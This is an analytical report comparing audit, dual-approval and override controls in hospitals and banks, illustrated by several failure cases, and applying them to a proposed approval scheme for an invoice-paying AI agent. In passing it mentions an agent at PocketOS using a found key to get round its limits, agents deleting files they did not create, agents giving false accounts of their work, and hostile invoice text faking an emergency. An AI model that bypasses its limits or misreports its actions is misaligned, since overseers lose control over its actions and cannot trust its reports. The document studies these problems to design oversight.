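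On paper, this is a large advance on a few manual checks a year. The instruction contains no results, so it doesn't show how many look-ups the hospital has examined or how long a case takes. It also may not be typical, since *Loggføring av aktivitet og kontroll av logger*, from Sykehuset i Vestfold in the same region, describes the same analysis but applies it only if the hospital has decided to introduce it.

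A recent case suggests that gaps remain outside the hospitals too. *Mistenkjer at sjukepleiar har snoka i 76 journalar* (Hole, 2026) reports that a municipality in western Norway alleges that one of its nurses opened the records of 76 patients over more than two years, from 2024 to 2026. The municipality says most of the look-ups happened when she was off duty, many of them late at night. The nurse denies doing anything wrong.

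If the allegation is correct, simple checks of the municipality's own log should have caught this much earlier. By the sampling formula above, a random 5% of look-ups would have had a 98% chance of including at least one of 76 improper ones. Comparing the log with the staff roster would probably have been even quicker. Anne Kjersti Befring, one of the legal experts Hole interviewed, points out that the log makes it very easy to see whether someone was at work. Some off-duty look-ups are legitimate, such as when a nurse finishes notes at home, but 76 patients over two years would be hard to explain that way.

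### A warning on the same night

Finding a violation helps only if someone acts on it. The best evidence on this comes from *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022), which tested a very cheap response, an email warning, at a large US academic medical center.

From January to July 2018, the hospital's monitoring system flagged 444 employees who had opened the record of a patient they weren't treating and had no permission to see. The hospital emailed 219 of them the same night to say that it knew they had opened a record for no apparent work reason, and that looking without permission breached the patient's privacy. The other 225 received no email. To avoid disturbing the trial, the hospital waited until it was over to discipline everyone under its usual policy.

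| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat accesses | 4 | 326 |
| Repeat accesses to the same patient's record | 4 | 313 |

The warning cut the share of repeat offenders by 95%. Few controls in this field have produced an effect that large in real work.

The paper describes the trial as "nonrandomized" in one place and the warned employees as "randomly selected" in another. Its description of the statistics also includes a sentence about Medicaid costs at nonprofit and for-profit hospitals, evidently left over from a different study. Neither problem is likely to explain a gap between 4 people and 90, especially as the hospital flagged both groups on the same days.

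A bigger limitation is that the result depends on the monitoring system, which the paper doesn't name. Nick Culbertson, one of the three authors, worked at Protenus, a company that sells software for detecting improper access to patient records, so he had a commercial interest in a result that favors monitoring. The hospital later confirmed that every access in the study was a violation, but the paper doesn't report how many false alarms the system raised or how many violations it missed. If warned employees started getting the information in ways the system didn't detect, such as asking a colleague, the trial would have counted them as reformed.

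Of the 326 repeat accesses by unwarned employees, 313 (96%) were to the record they had opened the first time. Jiang and colleagues don't explain this. The most likely reason is that people snoop on someone in particular. An employee who wants to know how a sick relative or former partner is doing will keep checking that person's record and has no interest in other patients. The hospital bans looking up family, friends and coworkers without written permission, but some employees may not have known that the ban covered a relative they were worried about.

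The detection system could also have produced part of the pattern. If it flags snooping based on a link between the employee and the person whose records were opened, such as a shared surname or address, it will flag the same pair repeatedly and miss an employee who browses strangers' records.

The trial mainly shows that an email stops an employee from going back to the same patient's record. Warned employees made no repeat accesses to a different patient's record, while unwarned employees made 13, but a few people could have been responsible for all 13. The trial is therefore weak evidence that one email would end a habit of browsing records, like the one alleged against the Norwegian nurse.

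The email may have worked as a correction, by teaching employees the rule, or as a deterrent, by showing them that somebody was watching. The trial can't separate these effects, and the difference matters for AI agents, which can be corrected but not deterred. The people who run them can respond to both. If a developer received a message the same night saying that their agent had deleted files it didn't create, and which rule had allowed it, they might narrow the rule before the next session. The trial didn't test this, but it would be easy to try.

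### Coverage, speed and feedback

The Norwegian hospitals kept complete logs but did little review, while the US hospital reviewed its logs automatically and promptly messaged the employee involved. The comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that hospitals gain little from more detailed logs if nobody reviews them, or from better detection if the employee hears nothing for a year.

In the US trial, 27% of repeat accesses by unwarned employees came within ten days of the first access and 83% within 90 days. A warning that took ten days would have been too late for about a quarter of these repeats, and one from a quarterly check would often have been too late for most. Both percentages are probably somewhat too high, because the trial ended after seven months and missed later repeats. They still support the advice in Normen's *Logging og oppfølging av logger*, guidance for the Norwegian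 health sector, that organizations should analyze logs before an incident has serious consequences, preferably within a week.

An agent's actions need to be reviewed much more often than a person's. An agent can repeat an action hundreds of times in an hour, so a weekly review that would be soon enough for a nurse could come far too late for an agent left running overnight.

Full audit coverage is easier for agents than for clinicians. A bank can reconcile every wire because it has a separate record of what the customer ordered. A hospital often has no such record for a look-up, so it has to rely on statistics. Agent sessions usually begin with a written request, and a company can keep that request together with the approvals and the resulting changes. A model could then compare every session with its instructions, and a person would see only the mismatches.

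Unlike the automated reviewer that checks actions beforehand, such a reviewer could see what the commands did, including whether "job abc123" belonged to the user. It would also have to read material from files and web pages, some of it possibly hostile, so letting it raise alarms would be safer than letting it change permissions. It would face the hospitals' problem with rare events too. If only one session in 10,000 contains serious overreach, even a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 100 false alarms for every real case.

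At present most developers are closer to the Norwegian hospitals of 2014, since few of them report logging or auditing what their agents do.

### Harm on the first occasion

The 95% reduction in the US trial applies to employees who had already opened a record they had no right to see. If all 444 had behaved like the unwarned group, they would have made about 1,090 improper accesses in total, compared with about 450 if the hospital had warned them all. Warning everyone would therefore have prevented 58% of the total. Nearly all the rest would have been first offenses, which follow-up can prevent only if employees expect it.

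Auditing after the fact cannot make an employee forget a diagnosis. The harm can also spread beyond the patients involved. Karin Müller Mikaelsen, the county medical officer whose office is investigating the Norwegian nurse, told Hole it would be very serious if patients became reluctant to share information that staff need to help them.

Auditing has the same limit when an agent sends customer records to the wrong address or releases a payment that the bank can't recall. A same-night audit could stop a second message or payment. To prevent the first, the company needs to restrict what the agent can reach or have an effective check before it acts.

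## Case reports of failed controls in banks and a hospital

The records of four failures at banks and one at a hospital are detailed enough to reconstruct what people saw when they let something harmful through. Each organization had a control where the harm began, but someone got past it, in most cases without meaning any harm.

### Three approvals and one mistaken belief

In August 2020 Citibank was handling loan payments for Revlon, the cosmetics company. According to Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022), Citibank had to send lenders $7.8 million in interest as part of a restructuring of $1.8 billion in loans, most of which were not due for another three years. The bank's software, Flexcube, had no simple way to do this. Staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were paying off the loan, then redirect the principal to an internal account to keep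 it in the bank.

The payment required one person to enter it, a second to check it, and a Citibank manager to give final approval. Judge Jesse Furman, who tried the resulting lawsuit, found that all three believed they could keep the principal inside the bank by entering the internal account in one field, labelled "principal". They actually needed to enter it in three fields. The manager approved the payment, noting that the principal was going to the internal account, and Citibank sent the lenders almost $900 million of its own money.

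Before the last click, the software warned that funds would leave the bank but didn't give the amount. Someone who expected to send $7.8 million in interest had no reason to stop.

The three checks were completely dependent, in the nuclear handbook's terms, because all three people held the same wrong belief about the screen. Even a careful checker with that belief would have found the principal field correctly filled in and approved. The total about to leave the bank would have been much harder to misunderstand than that field.

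Citibank discovered the mistake the next day, but lenders who had received about $500 million refused to return it. The trial court ruled in their favor in 2021. An appeals court overturned that decision in 2022, and by that December, 28 months after the mistaken approval, Citibank had settled with all ten lenders, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

### 711 warnings in one box

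On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm set out to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units instead of the field for dollars, which created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the UK's financial conduct regulator, and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), from its bank supervisor, describe what the trader saw next:

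1. The trader checked the field that normally showed the basket's value. Its price feed was down, so the software multiplied the quantity by −1 and displayed −58,000,000. This looked like the expected number. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.
2. A box appeared with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The two options were "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The trader chose the override without going through the list.
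3. A second box, headed "Final Trade Confirmation", gave the number of remaining orders and their total value, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK".

The total had dropped from $444 billion because 65 of the warnings were for hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The others were for soft blocks, which a trader can dismiss. The soft-block warning about the value of the whole basket was at the bottom of the list, and it didn't show the value because market data was missing.

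The FCA criticized the firm for letting traders dismiss so many warnings unread. The layout can't be the whole explanation, though, because the final box was short and showed a total more than 3,000 times the intended one. The trader had already checked the value and seen the expected figure, which probably made the next two boxes look like formalities. The trader who answered those boxes had also made the original mistake.

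| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system did not accept them | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended them during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| They stayed open until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Automatic limits therefore held back more than 90% of the mistake by value, but the firm still sold $1.4 billion of shares in 14 minutes and lost $48 million. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

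The most important missing control was a hard limit on the value of a whole basket. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013. At its 2022 setting of $4 billion, that limit would have cancelled the entire order. London also had no hard limit on orders that were very large compared with a stock's normal daily trading, although it applied one to orders that took a different route to the market.

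Another control was designed to suspend trading in a stock after a sharp price move. Staff had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020 because of the pandemic's effect on markets, and nobody had reviewed it since. Like the Cursor user who turned off delete protection for one cleanup, they had a good reason for the exception but set no end date.

The teams monitoring trades did not intervene in time. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the order went in. That desk did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders while its staff called colleagues and read newswires to find out why the market was falling. A separate team's system filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and that team did not send its email until 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

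The trader found the mistake while using a different system to check that a junior colleague had booked another trade correctly. That system should have shown a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if prices rose. Instead, it showed an $800 million position in the opposite direction that was growing.

The firm had reason to expect these failures. The Prudential Regulation Authority had repeatedly criticized its trading controls since 2018, and an internal audit that year judged that 4 of the 19 controls it tested in this line of business were not designed effectively. The firm introduced the basket limit in London 11 days after the trade. The two regulators fined the firm about £62 million in total.

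### Fifteen zeros

In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. What is publicly known comes mainly from *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’* (Gandel and Franklin, 2025), which drew on an internal record and people familiar with the incident. The public account is therefore less complete than the regulators' findings on the London trade.

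The bank's sanctions filter had stopped four small payments to an account in Brazil. Staff cleared them, but the payments stayed stuck in the system, and the technology team told an employee to enter them by hand in a rarely used back-up screen. The amount field on that screen was pre-filled with 15 zeros, which the user had to delete. The employee didn't delete them, a second official whose job was to check the transaction missed the error, and the payment went through at the start of the next business day.

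A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the credit appeared, and Citigroup reversed it several hours later. No money left the bank, and Citigroup said its controls would have stopped any funds from leaving. That is plausible, since the entry was between two of its own ledger accounts, but the incident did not test those controls.

Gandel and Franklin don't report what the second official saw. If it was the completed form, this was a primed check, and the official may have compared names and account numbers without reading the amount closely. Retyping the amount from the original request would have exposed the mistake. Almost any hard limit on the amount would have exposed it too, since $81 trillion is more than any bank could pay.

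### Guarantees missing from the ledger

The staff in the first three cases were trying to do their jobs properly. At Punjab National Bank, a large, mostly state-owned Indian bank, investigators say insiders were helping a customer defraud the bank. The most detailed account is in Westminster Magistrates' Court's *The Government of India v Nirav Deepak Modi* (2021), a British ruling on whether to extradite the jeweler Nirav Modi. The judge had to decide only whether there was enough evidence for a court to convict Modi, so the ruling is not a finding of guilt. Modi was still in a British prison and contesting extradition in May 2025, according to the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC).

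The alleged fraud used letters of undertaking, in which a bank promises to repay a foreign lender if its customer doesn't. The branch head was supposed to approve a letter only if the customer had enough approved credit or put up cash. Staff would then send the letter over SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use, and record it in the bank's own ledger. The two systems were not linked, so an official could send a letter without recording it.

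Bank witnesses said that Gokulnath Shetty, a deputy manager in Mumbai, did this for years. They counted 1,208 unrecorded letters for Modi's group between 2011 and 2017. In early 2018 the bank was still liable for 150 of them, worth about $1 billion. The Reserve Bank of India put the wider fraud at $1.77 billion in *RBI’s statement on fraud in Punjab National Bank* (2018).

SWIFT messages needed both a sender and a reviewer, but Shetty had passwords that let him act as both, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Astro Awani and based on court documents and interviews. In at least some cases, a more junior official could do the same. A senior executive at the bank said that sharing passwords was not best practice but happened in busy Indian banks. The software could therefore record two approvals when only one person had made a decision.

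The paper records were missing as well. An employee of Modi's company said he delivered the application documents to Shetty and collected the bank's originals a few days later. An auditor who visited the branch would have found no ledger entry or file.

Branch staff discovered the scheme after Shetty retired in May 2017. When Modi's firms asked for new letters in January 2018, the new staff asked them to put up the full amount in cash. The firms replied that they had used this kind of credit for years. Staff looked for the earlier letters, found eight that were about to fall due and had never been entered in the ledger, and then searched for more. The bank first reported a loss of about $44 million to the police, and within weeks the figure was more than 20 times that.

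Onmanorama (2018), in a Reuters story about the bank's internal investigation, reports that the branch could have detected the fraudulent letters much earlier by reconciling its SWIFT messages every day, as it was supposed to. In another Reuters story carried by Onmanorama (2018), a central bank official said that neither the auditors nor the central bank's own inspectors had pointed out the problem in six years. The internal report named 54 people, from clerks to heads of regional offices, according to Scroll.in. Most of them may have been careless rather than corrupt, but carelessness also helps an insider commit fraud.

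Modi's lawyers argued instead that senior people at the bank knew about the lending and that it was an ordinary commercial arrangement. The judge thought the missing ledger entries counted strongly against this. If the lawyers were right, managers would have learned nothing new from reconciliation, and the failure would lie with the people who were supposed to act on what they knew.

### An override for a drug already approved

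On 26 December 2017, a doctor ordered Versed, a sedative, for a patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville who was anxious about a scan. The order was in the drug cabinet's system by 2:47 p.m., and a pharmacist verified it two minutes later, according to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' federal inspection report, *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018). The nurse, RaDonda Vaught, searched for Versed at the cabinet and couldn't find it. She then used the override, which gave her access to many more drugs without a pharmacist's review. She typed "VE" and took the first drug on the list, vecuronium, which paralyzes the muscles, including those needed for breathing.

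The right drug was already on the patient's profile under its generic name, midazolam, according to a University of Florida (2022) summary of the case. So Vaught used an emergency route to get around a naming problem, even though she already had the approval she needed.

Vaught told inspectors that she was talking to a trainee while she searched. She read the mixing directions on the back of the vial but did not recheck the name. Versed comes as a liquid and needs no mixing, so the directions were another sign that she had the wrong drug. She gave the injection and left. Radiology staff could see the patient on a camera, but the picture wasn't sharp enough to show breathing. A transporter later found the patient unresponsive. One technician guessed that the patient had been alone for about 30 minutes by then. The patient died early the next morning.

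Hospital policy classed vecuronium as a high-alert drug. The policy let staff take such drugs before a pharmacist's review if a delay would harm the patient. A patient waiting for a scan hardly met that condition, but the cabinet's design left the nurse to decide whether it applied.

Vaught had handed the vial in a bag to another nurse, who read the label and saw the mistake within 15 minutes. In the simulation trial described earlier, every pair of nurses who double-checked noticed a wrong vial, but in this case the second nurse read the label only after the injection.

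Vaught told the state nursing board, "Overriding was something we did as part of our practice every day." According to Daily Nurse, she said that this patient's care alone had required at least 20 overrides in three days, and that the hospital had told nurses to use them because a new records system was causing delays. GPB reports that Vanderbilt has neither confirmed nor denied giving that instruction. Trial testimony conflicts on whether the cabinet problems had been fixed. The hospital's medication safety officer said that staff had resolved them weeks before the death, while NewsChannel 5 reported a witness's testimony that the software was down at the time and nurses had to use overrides.

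The unit's override log could settle much of this, but nobody has published it. If Vaught's figure is roughly right, an override there was no more alarming than a secretary's self-authorized access at Sørlandet and would not have prompted anyone to slow down.

Prosecutors treated the override as reckless and as a basis for charging Vaught with reckless homicide. A state investigator testified that the hospital bore a "heavy" responsibility, according to KFF Health News' *In Nurse's Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears 'Heavy' Responsibility for Patient Death*. In 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of neglect of an impaired adult and the lesser charge of criminally negligent homicide, and the judge sentenced her to probation instead of prison.

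ECRI, a patient-safety organization, argues that prosecution will lead people to hide errors, and that the threat of punishment can't prevent unintentional mistakes. The second argument holds for picking the wrong vial but is weaker for deciding not to read the label, because people can choose to take more care. Advisory Board (2022) cites two experts, a former head of the Institute for Safe Medication Practices and a nurse attorney, who agreed that overrides were common but still criticized Vaught's conduct.

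These positions are more compatible than they sound. Vaught failed to do something basic, and the hospital let nurses quickly obtain a paralyzing drug through the same override that some of them may have used many times a day for harmless things. The jury had to decide about one nurse, while a hospital has to expect that another will eventually be distracted at the cabinet.

Drug cabinet makers have since restricted the override but kept it. Omnicell added an option in 2020 to require users to type five letters of a drug's name, and BD made five letters standard in 2022, according to EBSCO. Typing "VERSE" will not bring up vecuronium. Vanderbilt's correction plan included new rules on monitoring patients who receive high-alert drugs, which would give staff a chance to notice the harm if a patient received the wrong drug again.

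### How the failures differ

| Case | How the control failed | How someone noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Revlon payment | Shared misunderstanding | Citibank found the mistake the next day |
| London trade | Ignored warnings | The trader looked at a separate risk system |
| $81 trillion credit | Two people missed the amount | A third employee saw odd account balances |
| Punjab National Bank | Collusion, with shared passwords | New staff looked for records that didn't exist |
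| Vanderbilt | Routine override | A second nurse read the label |

A control that would have prevented one of these failures might not have prevented another. A fourth approver with the same training would probably have approved the Revlon payment too. One more warning would not have stopped the London trade, but a hard limit would have. At Punjab National Bank, a hard limit in the ledger would not have stopped the guarantees, because they were never entered there. A daily comparison of the ledger with the SWIFT records could have exposed them even if everyone at the SWIFT terminal was dishonest, provided someone outside that group made the comparison.

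The types also overlap. The London trader ignored warnings partly because of a misleading number, and routine password sharing made the fraud in Mumbai easier. The $81 trillion credit is hard to classify without knowing what the second official looked at.

In four of the five cases, the person who noticed the problem was looking at something other than the approval screen. This fits the evidence on independent checks, but it is a little circular, because the count leaves out anyone who looked at the approval screen and saw nothing wrong.

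Every case except the fraud also began with a departure from the usual way of working. Citibank's staff had to pretend that Revlon was repaying its loan. The London trader's usual tool for building baskets was unavailable that morning. The $280 went through a back-up screen, and Vaught used an override because her search had failed. People have less practice with unusual methods, and the organization may have put fewer safeguards on them. An agent that looks for another method after a command is blocked is also departing from its usual way of working, as the agent at PocketOS was when it found the key.

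### What case reports leave out

Case reports rarely cover controls that worked, so they can't show what share of errors a control stops. Suppose that second approvers at a bank stop 990 of every 1,000 serious payment errors. Regulators and reporters hear about some of the other ten, and every published case involves an approver who failed. The published cases would look the same if the approvers had stopped only ten of the 1,000. These five cases are therefore not evidence that dual control is generally useless.

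Even serious failures can stay hidden. Gandel and Franklin note that banks don't have to report near misses to regulators, so nobody has a full count for the industry. Citing an internal document, they report that Citigroup had ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024 and 13 the year before, a drop small enough to be chance. At Vanderbilt, inspectors came ten months after the death because of a complaint. They found that the hospital had not reported the death to the state health department as the law required.

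Three of the five cases come from Citigroup. Its controls may have been worse than its rivals', and the regulators' criticism gives some support to this. But its mistakes may also have been more likely to become public, because it was under close supervision, fought a public lawsuit over the Revlon payment, and had insiders who talked to reporters. The table would not include similar mistakes at other banks that never became public.

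The official accounts also served purposes beyond explaining what happened. Citigroup settled with both UK regulators in return for a 30% discount on its fines, so no tribunal tested their findings. Vanderbilt began its correction plan by stating that it admitted nothing. Investigators who know the outcome can easily identify a limit that would have prevented it, but they seldom count the legitimate work that the limit would have blocked. The missing basket limit in London is a stronger example than most, because traders in New York had worked under one for nine years.

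Revlon is a single case, but it disproves the claim that three approvals make a gross error practically impossible. To learn how often approvers catch errors, a bank would have to record every payment that a checker sends back and the reason for it. It would also have to plant some errors, since a log of refusals can't include the errors that everybody missed.

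## An approval and override scheme for AI agents

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its invoices. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to a purchase order, records it in the ledger and pays the supplier. It sends about $2 million a day, and three people in the finance department can approve its actions. This example uses invented volumes, losses and costs. The catch rates are guesses too, although the experiments suggest which guesses are reasonable.

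### Sorting the agent's actions

The scheme sorts actions by whether the company can undo them, how far their effects reach and how much money is at stake. Reach matters because changing a supplier's bank details moves no money but redirects every later payment. A single rule for each tool, such as "ask before using the payment tool", would treat a $40 courier bill and a $400,000 machine alike, and broad categories were part of the problem with user-written rules in Yan's experiment.

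| Rule | Actions | Number per day | Chance of harm | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs freely | Read invoices, match them to orders, draft entries | 1,500 | 1 in 10,000 | $20 |
| Automated reviewer decides | Ledger entries; payments up to $10,000 to known suppliers | 400 | 1 in 400 | $1,000 |
| One person approves | Payments of $10,000 to $200,000 to known suppliers | 40 | 1 in 400 | $30,000 |
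| Two people approve | Larger payments; new suppliers; changed bank details | 4 | 1 in 100 | $100,000 |
| Never | Change its own permissions or logs; pay an account outside the supplier register; send more than $4 million in a day | 0 | | |

A known supplier is one whose bank details the finance staff have already checked. The dollar boundaries come from the earlier rule on when an approval is worth requesting, with three assumptions:

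- The automated reviewer catches 80% of harmful actions and costs 5 cents per action, including the cost of wrong refusals. Two of the three reviewers that Yang and colleagues tested did about this well once each request stated its scope.
- One approver catches 40% of the harmful actions that the reviewer missed. Each approval costs $2, half of it for a minute of the approver's time and half for delay and wrong refusals.
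- A second approver who works independently catches a third of what the first one missed, which is roughly what a second nurse added in the 2026 simulation trial. This check costs $20 because it can include a phone call.

The first approver therefore prevents 8% of an action's original expected loss (40% of the 20% that remains after the automated review). A $2 approval is worthwhile when that expected loss is above $25. If one payment in 400 is harmful and the company loses the whole amount, this threshold corresponds to a payment of $10,000. The second approver prevents another 4%, so a $20 check is worthwhile when the original expected loss is above $500, which corresponds to a payment of $200,000. New suppliers and changed bank details go to two people whatever the amount, because a mistake there affects later payments too.

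Many small payments can add up to a large one, so the company should apply the limits to each supplier's weekly total. Three payments of $4,000 would then count as $12,000, and the third would go to a person. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a published scoring system for agents, lists such accumulation as a separate risk. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, calls limits on accumulated actions one of the main unsolved problems. Payments are easy to add up, but it is much harder to tell when a hundred harmless look-ups have together revealed a secret.

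The company's bank and accounting system should enforce the "never" rules, since the agent at PocketOS used a key it found to get around its intended limits. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes the same arrangement for agents that manage servers, so that the server platform itself refuses forbidden changes even if an agent reaches it directly with a stolen credential. The $4 million limit is twice the normal daily total and resembles the limit on a whole basket of shares that Citigroup had in New York but not in London.

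"Never" applies only to the agent, so people can still make an exceptional payment through the bank. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that detection and recovery are not enough when a harm is irreversible and larger than the institution can accept. The agent must then lack permission for the action, or the action must go through a separate route with its own authorization and no agent involved.

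A company can also move an action to a less strict tier by making it reversible. If the agent schedules small payments during the day and the bank sends them at 5 p.m., people have several hours to cancel a mistake.

### Prompts and losses

With no checks, the company would lose about $8,000 a day: $1,000 on small payments, $3,000 on medium payments and $4,000 on actions that need two people. Under the scheme, the automated reviewer cuts the loss on small payments to $200. For medium payments, the reviewer cuts the loss to $600 and the approver cuts it to $360. In the two-person tier, the loss falls to $800, then to $480 and finally to $320.

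| Approach | Prompts per approver per day | Expected loss per day |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | $8,000 |
| A person approves everything | About 650 | $7,600 |
| Automated reviewer alone | 0 | $1,600 |
| Automated reviewer, then a person for everything | About 650 | $1,520 |
| The tiered scheme | About 19 | $880 |

The two rows with 650 prompts assume that people catch 5% of harmful requests. Anthropic's testers did no better than that after 50 or more prompts. To match the tiered scheme without an automated reviewer, people asked to review every request would have to catch 89% of the harmful ones.

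Each of the three approvers gets about 19 prompts, a third of the total from 40 medium payments, four requests that each need two answers, and eight small payments that the automated reviewer is unsure about. Compared with the automated reviewer alone, the approvers prevent another $720 of losses a day and cost about $184.

The weakest assumption is that an approver catches 40% of the commands the reviewer missed. Anthropic's testers caught only 5% of such commands, while Hossain and colleagues' volunteers caught up to 76% of malicious requests when these were common. The one-person tier is worthwhile only if approvers catch more than about 13% of the missed commands that reach them, so a company has to measure whether they do.

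### Who approves

The user who gave the agent its task can approve actions that affect only their own work, because users often know unstated rules that no reviewer can see. At the invoice company, the clerk who runs the agent can decide which budget a bill belongs to.

If an action spends the company's money, changes records that other people rely on, or would be hard to undo, someone else must approve it. As in a bank, the approver can't be the person who ordered the goods or who runs the agent. The approver also shouldn't benefit from approving the action, as both officials did in the bribery experiment. The accountant who would have to explain a missing $150,000 is therefore a better choice than a manager waiting for the supplier's next delivery.

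For the two-person tier, the software sends the request to both approvers at the same time and hides each answer from the other. One approver reviews the prepared payment. The second sees only the original invoice and order, and types in the amount and account number, which the software compares with the prepared payment. If a supplier's bank details have changed, the second approver phones the supplier on a number already on file. This arrangement is meant to prevent a shared mistake like the one behind the Revlon payment. The software has to enforce it, because nurses rarely did the independent checks that hospital policy required.

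The log should name both the agent and the person it acts for. Podala Narasimha suggests a credential that carries both identities and allows only actions that both are permitted to take. In *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026), a system for scientific computing, the agent works under the user's own identity, so it can't exceed that user's privileges. This limit is useful for a researcher's jobs, but a finance director's privileges are far wider than an invoice agent needs.

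### What the approver sees

Each prompt should let the approver judge the result of the payment as well as the payment itself, because most of the improvement in Hossain and colleagues' experiment came from supplying missing facts. A prompt for a medium payment might contain this:

| Part of the prompt | Example |
|---|---|
| Original instruction | "Pay for goods that the warehouse has received" |
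| Exact action | Send $48,200 to the packaging supplier, account ending 4471, today |
| Consequence | The bank can't recall this payment. The supplier has already received $48,200 this week for the same $50,000 order. |
| Evidence | Links to the order, the invoice and the earlier payment |
| Missing evidence | No delivery record for this invoice |
| Source of the bank details | Supplier register, last changed in March 2025 |

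The exact action alone would look like a routine bill, but the consequence shows that it is probably a duplicate. The last row follows Surapani and colleagues' recommendation to check where the information behind an action came from as well as who authorized it. Bank details from an email attachment deserve more suspicion than details from the register.

The software should build the prompt from its own records, because agents gave false accounts in some of the 290 incident reports. Hossain and colleagues designed their monitor this way, so it never reads the agent's description of its own work. They warn that a confident but wrong summary could mislead approvers, and they have not yet tested whether people would notice one. The links to evidence help only if approvers sometimes open them.

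An approval covers the exact payment on the screen. If the agent changes the amount or the account, it has to ask again. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* likewise says that, for agents in general, permission for one action does not carry over to the next.

The approver can approve, correct or refuse the payment, or pass it to a colleague. There is no "don't ask again" button, because, as in a bank, the person who approves payments shouldn't also change the rules. If nobody answers, the agent doesn't pay.

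### Stopping the agent

In an emergency, someone may need to stop the agent or let it do something it normally can't, and these need very different rules. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a proposal for governing agents such as robots, separates them by treating interruption and takeover as different powers from advance approval and later review.

Anyone in the finance or IT department should be able to stop the invoice agent without asking permission or giving a reason. The stop button cuts the agent off from the bank. A message asking the agent to stop isn't enough, as Summer Yue found with her email agent. A mistaken stop does little harm, since most invoices can wait a few hours. Restarting the agent is riskier, so it requires an approver.

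The company also needs a way to work without the agent. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* uses "break-glass" to mean written manual procedures that staff rehearse before an agent fails. The finance staff should occasionally pay a few urgent invoices by hand, so they can still do it when the agent is off.

### Overriding a limit

Suppose the electricity supplier warns at 4 p.m. that it will cut off the factory at 6 p.m. unless it receives an overdue $250,000. One approver agrees to pay, but the other two are on a flight and can't be reached. The finance director, who is on call for such cases, may override the missing second approval under these rules:

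- The director must describe a specific harm that will happen before another approver can act. An override can't be used for new or changed bank details, because false urgency is a common feature of payment fraud, and it can't lift a "never" rule.
- The override covers one payment to one account. The Cursor user who turned off delete protection for a single cleanup left the rest of the project exposed.
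- It ends after an hour, or as soon as the bank sends the payment, unlike the trading control that Citigroup's staff relaxed without an end date.
- The software immediately notifies the absent approvers and someone outside the finance department, because a same-night message worked so well in the US hospital trial.
- On the next working day, someone who took no part compares the director's reason with the supplier's warning. A typed reason alone isn't enough, since half of those in Buenos Aires were unintelligible.

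Ardagna and colleagues would write the duty to notify into the access rule itself. In one of their examples, hospital staff may read the record of another doctor's patient in an emergency only if that doctor is off duty, and the system then notifies the doctor. Similarly, the payment rule lets the director override only when the usual approvers are unavailable.

### Should an agent ever override its own limits?

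Published definitions differ on whether emergency access can give an agent more power. *Break-Glass Access (Agent)*, a glossary entry from the software vendor Prefactor, defines emergency access as a procedure that grants the agent elevated permissions in a critical incident, with logging, a time limit and later review. It doesn't specify who starts the procedure. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) requires a human operator to sign each override with credentials that agents can't access. Software then checks the signature and the emergency policy before carrying out the action.

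The best argument for letting an agent override its limits is speed, which is also why hospitals allow break-glass access. At 3 a.m. the agent may be the first to notice a problem, and its request for help may go unanswered. If it sees an attacker inside a company's network, it may have only seconds to disconnect a server.

For payments, the risk of letting an agent override approval outweighs the benefit. Suppose once a year an emergency arises at night, nobody answers, and waiting until morning costs $20,000. If the agent could send up to $200,000 on its own authority, one wrong payment of that size in ten years would cancel the whole benefit. Hostile text in an invoice could cause such a payment by describing a false emergency. Reviewing the override later can't deter the agent and may not recover the money.

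The agent should therefore never grant itself a permission that people have not given it. It may stop its own work, hold a suspicious payment or ask a person for an override. *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), a draft internet standard, proposes a common protocol for such requests when a decision exceeds the agent's authorization.

People can decide in advance what an agent may do in an emergency they foresee, and set this as a standing rule. The company could let the agent pay the electricity supplier up to $20,000 at night if nobody answers within 30 minutes, but only to the existing account and at most once a month. A network operator could let an agent disconnect a server under attack, provided staff can reconnect it. These rules are similar to the planned exceptions in Ardagna and colleagues' hospital model.

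This prohibition could prove too strict for better agents. A company can test it safely by still withholding the override and having the agent record each time it would have used one. If staff later judged nearly all of those cases justified, they would have evidence for a wider standing rule.

### Reviewing approvals and overrides

Overrides should be rare enough for someone to examine every one. For ordinary payments, software outside the agent's control must compare each day's bank statement with the orders and the ledger. This would expose a payment with no matching record. Daily reconciliation could have exposed such payments at Punjab National Bank, but it was not done.

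A person also reads a random 5% of the small payments, or 20 a day. If this auditor recognizes 80% of the harmful ones, a single harmful payment has only a 4% chance of being caught. But if the agent repeats the same mistake ten times a day, the auditor has an 87% chance of finding it within a week.

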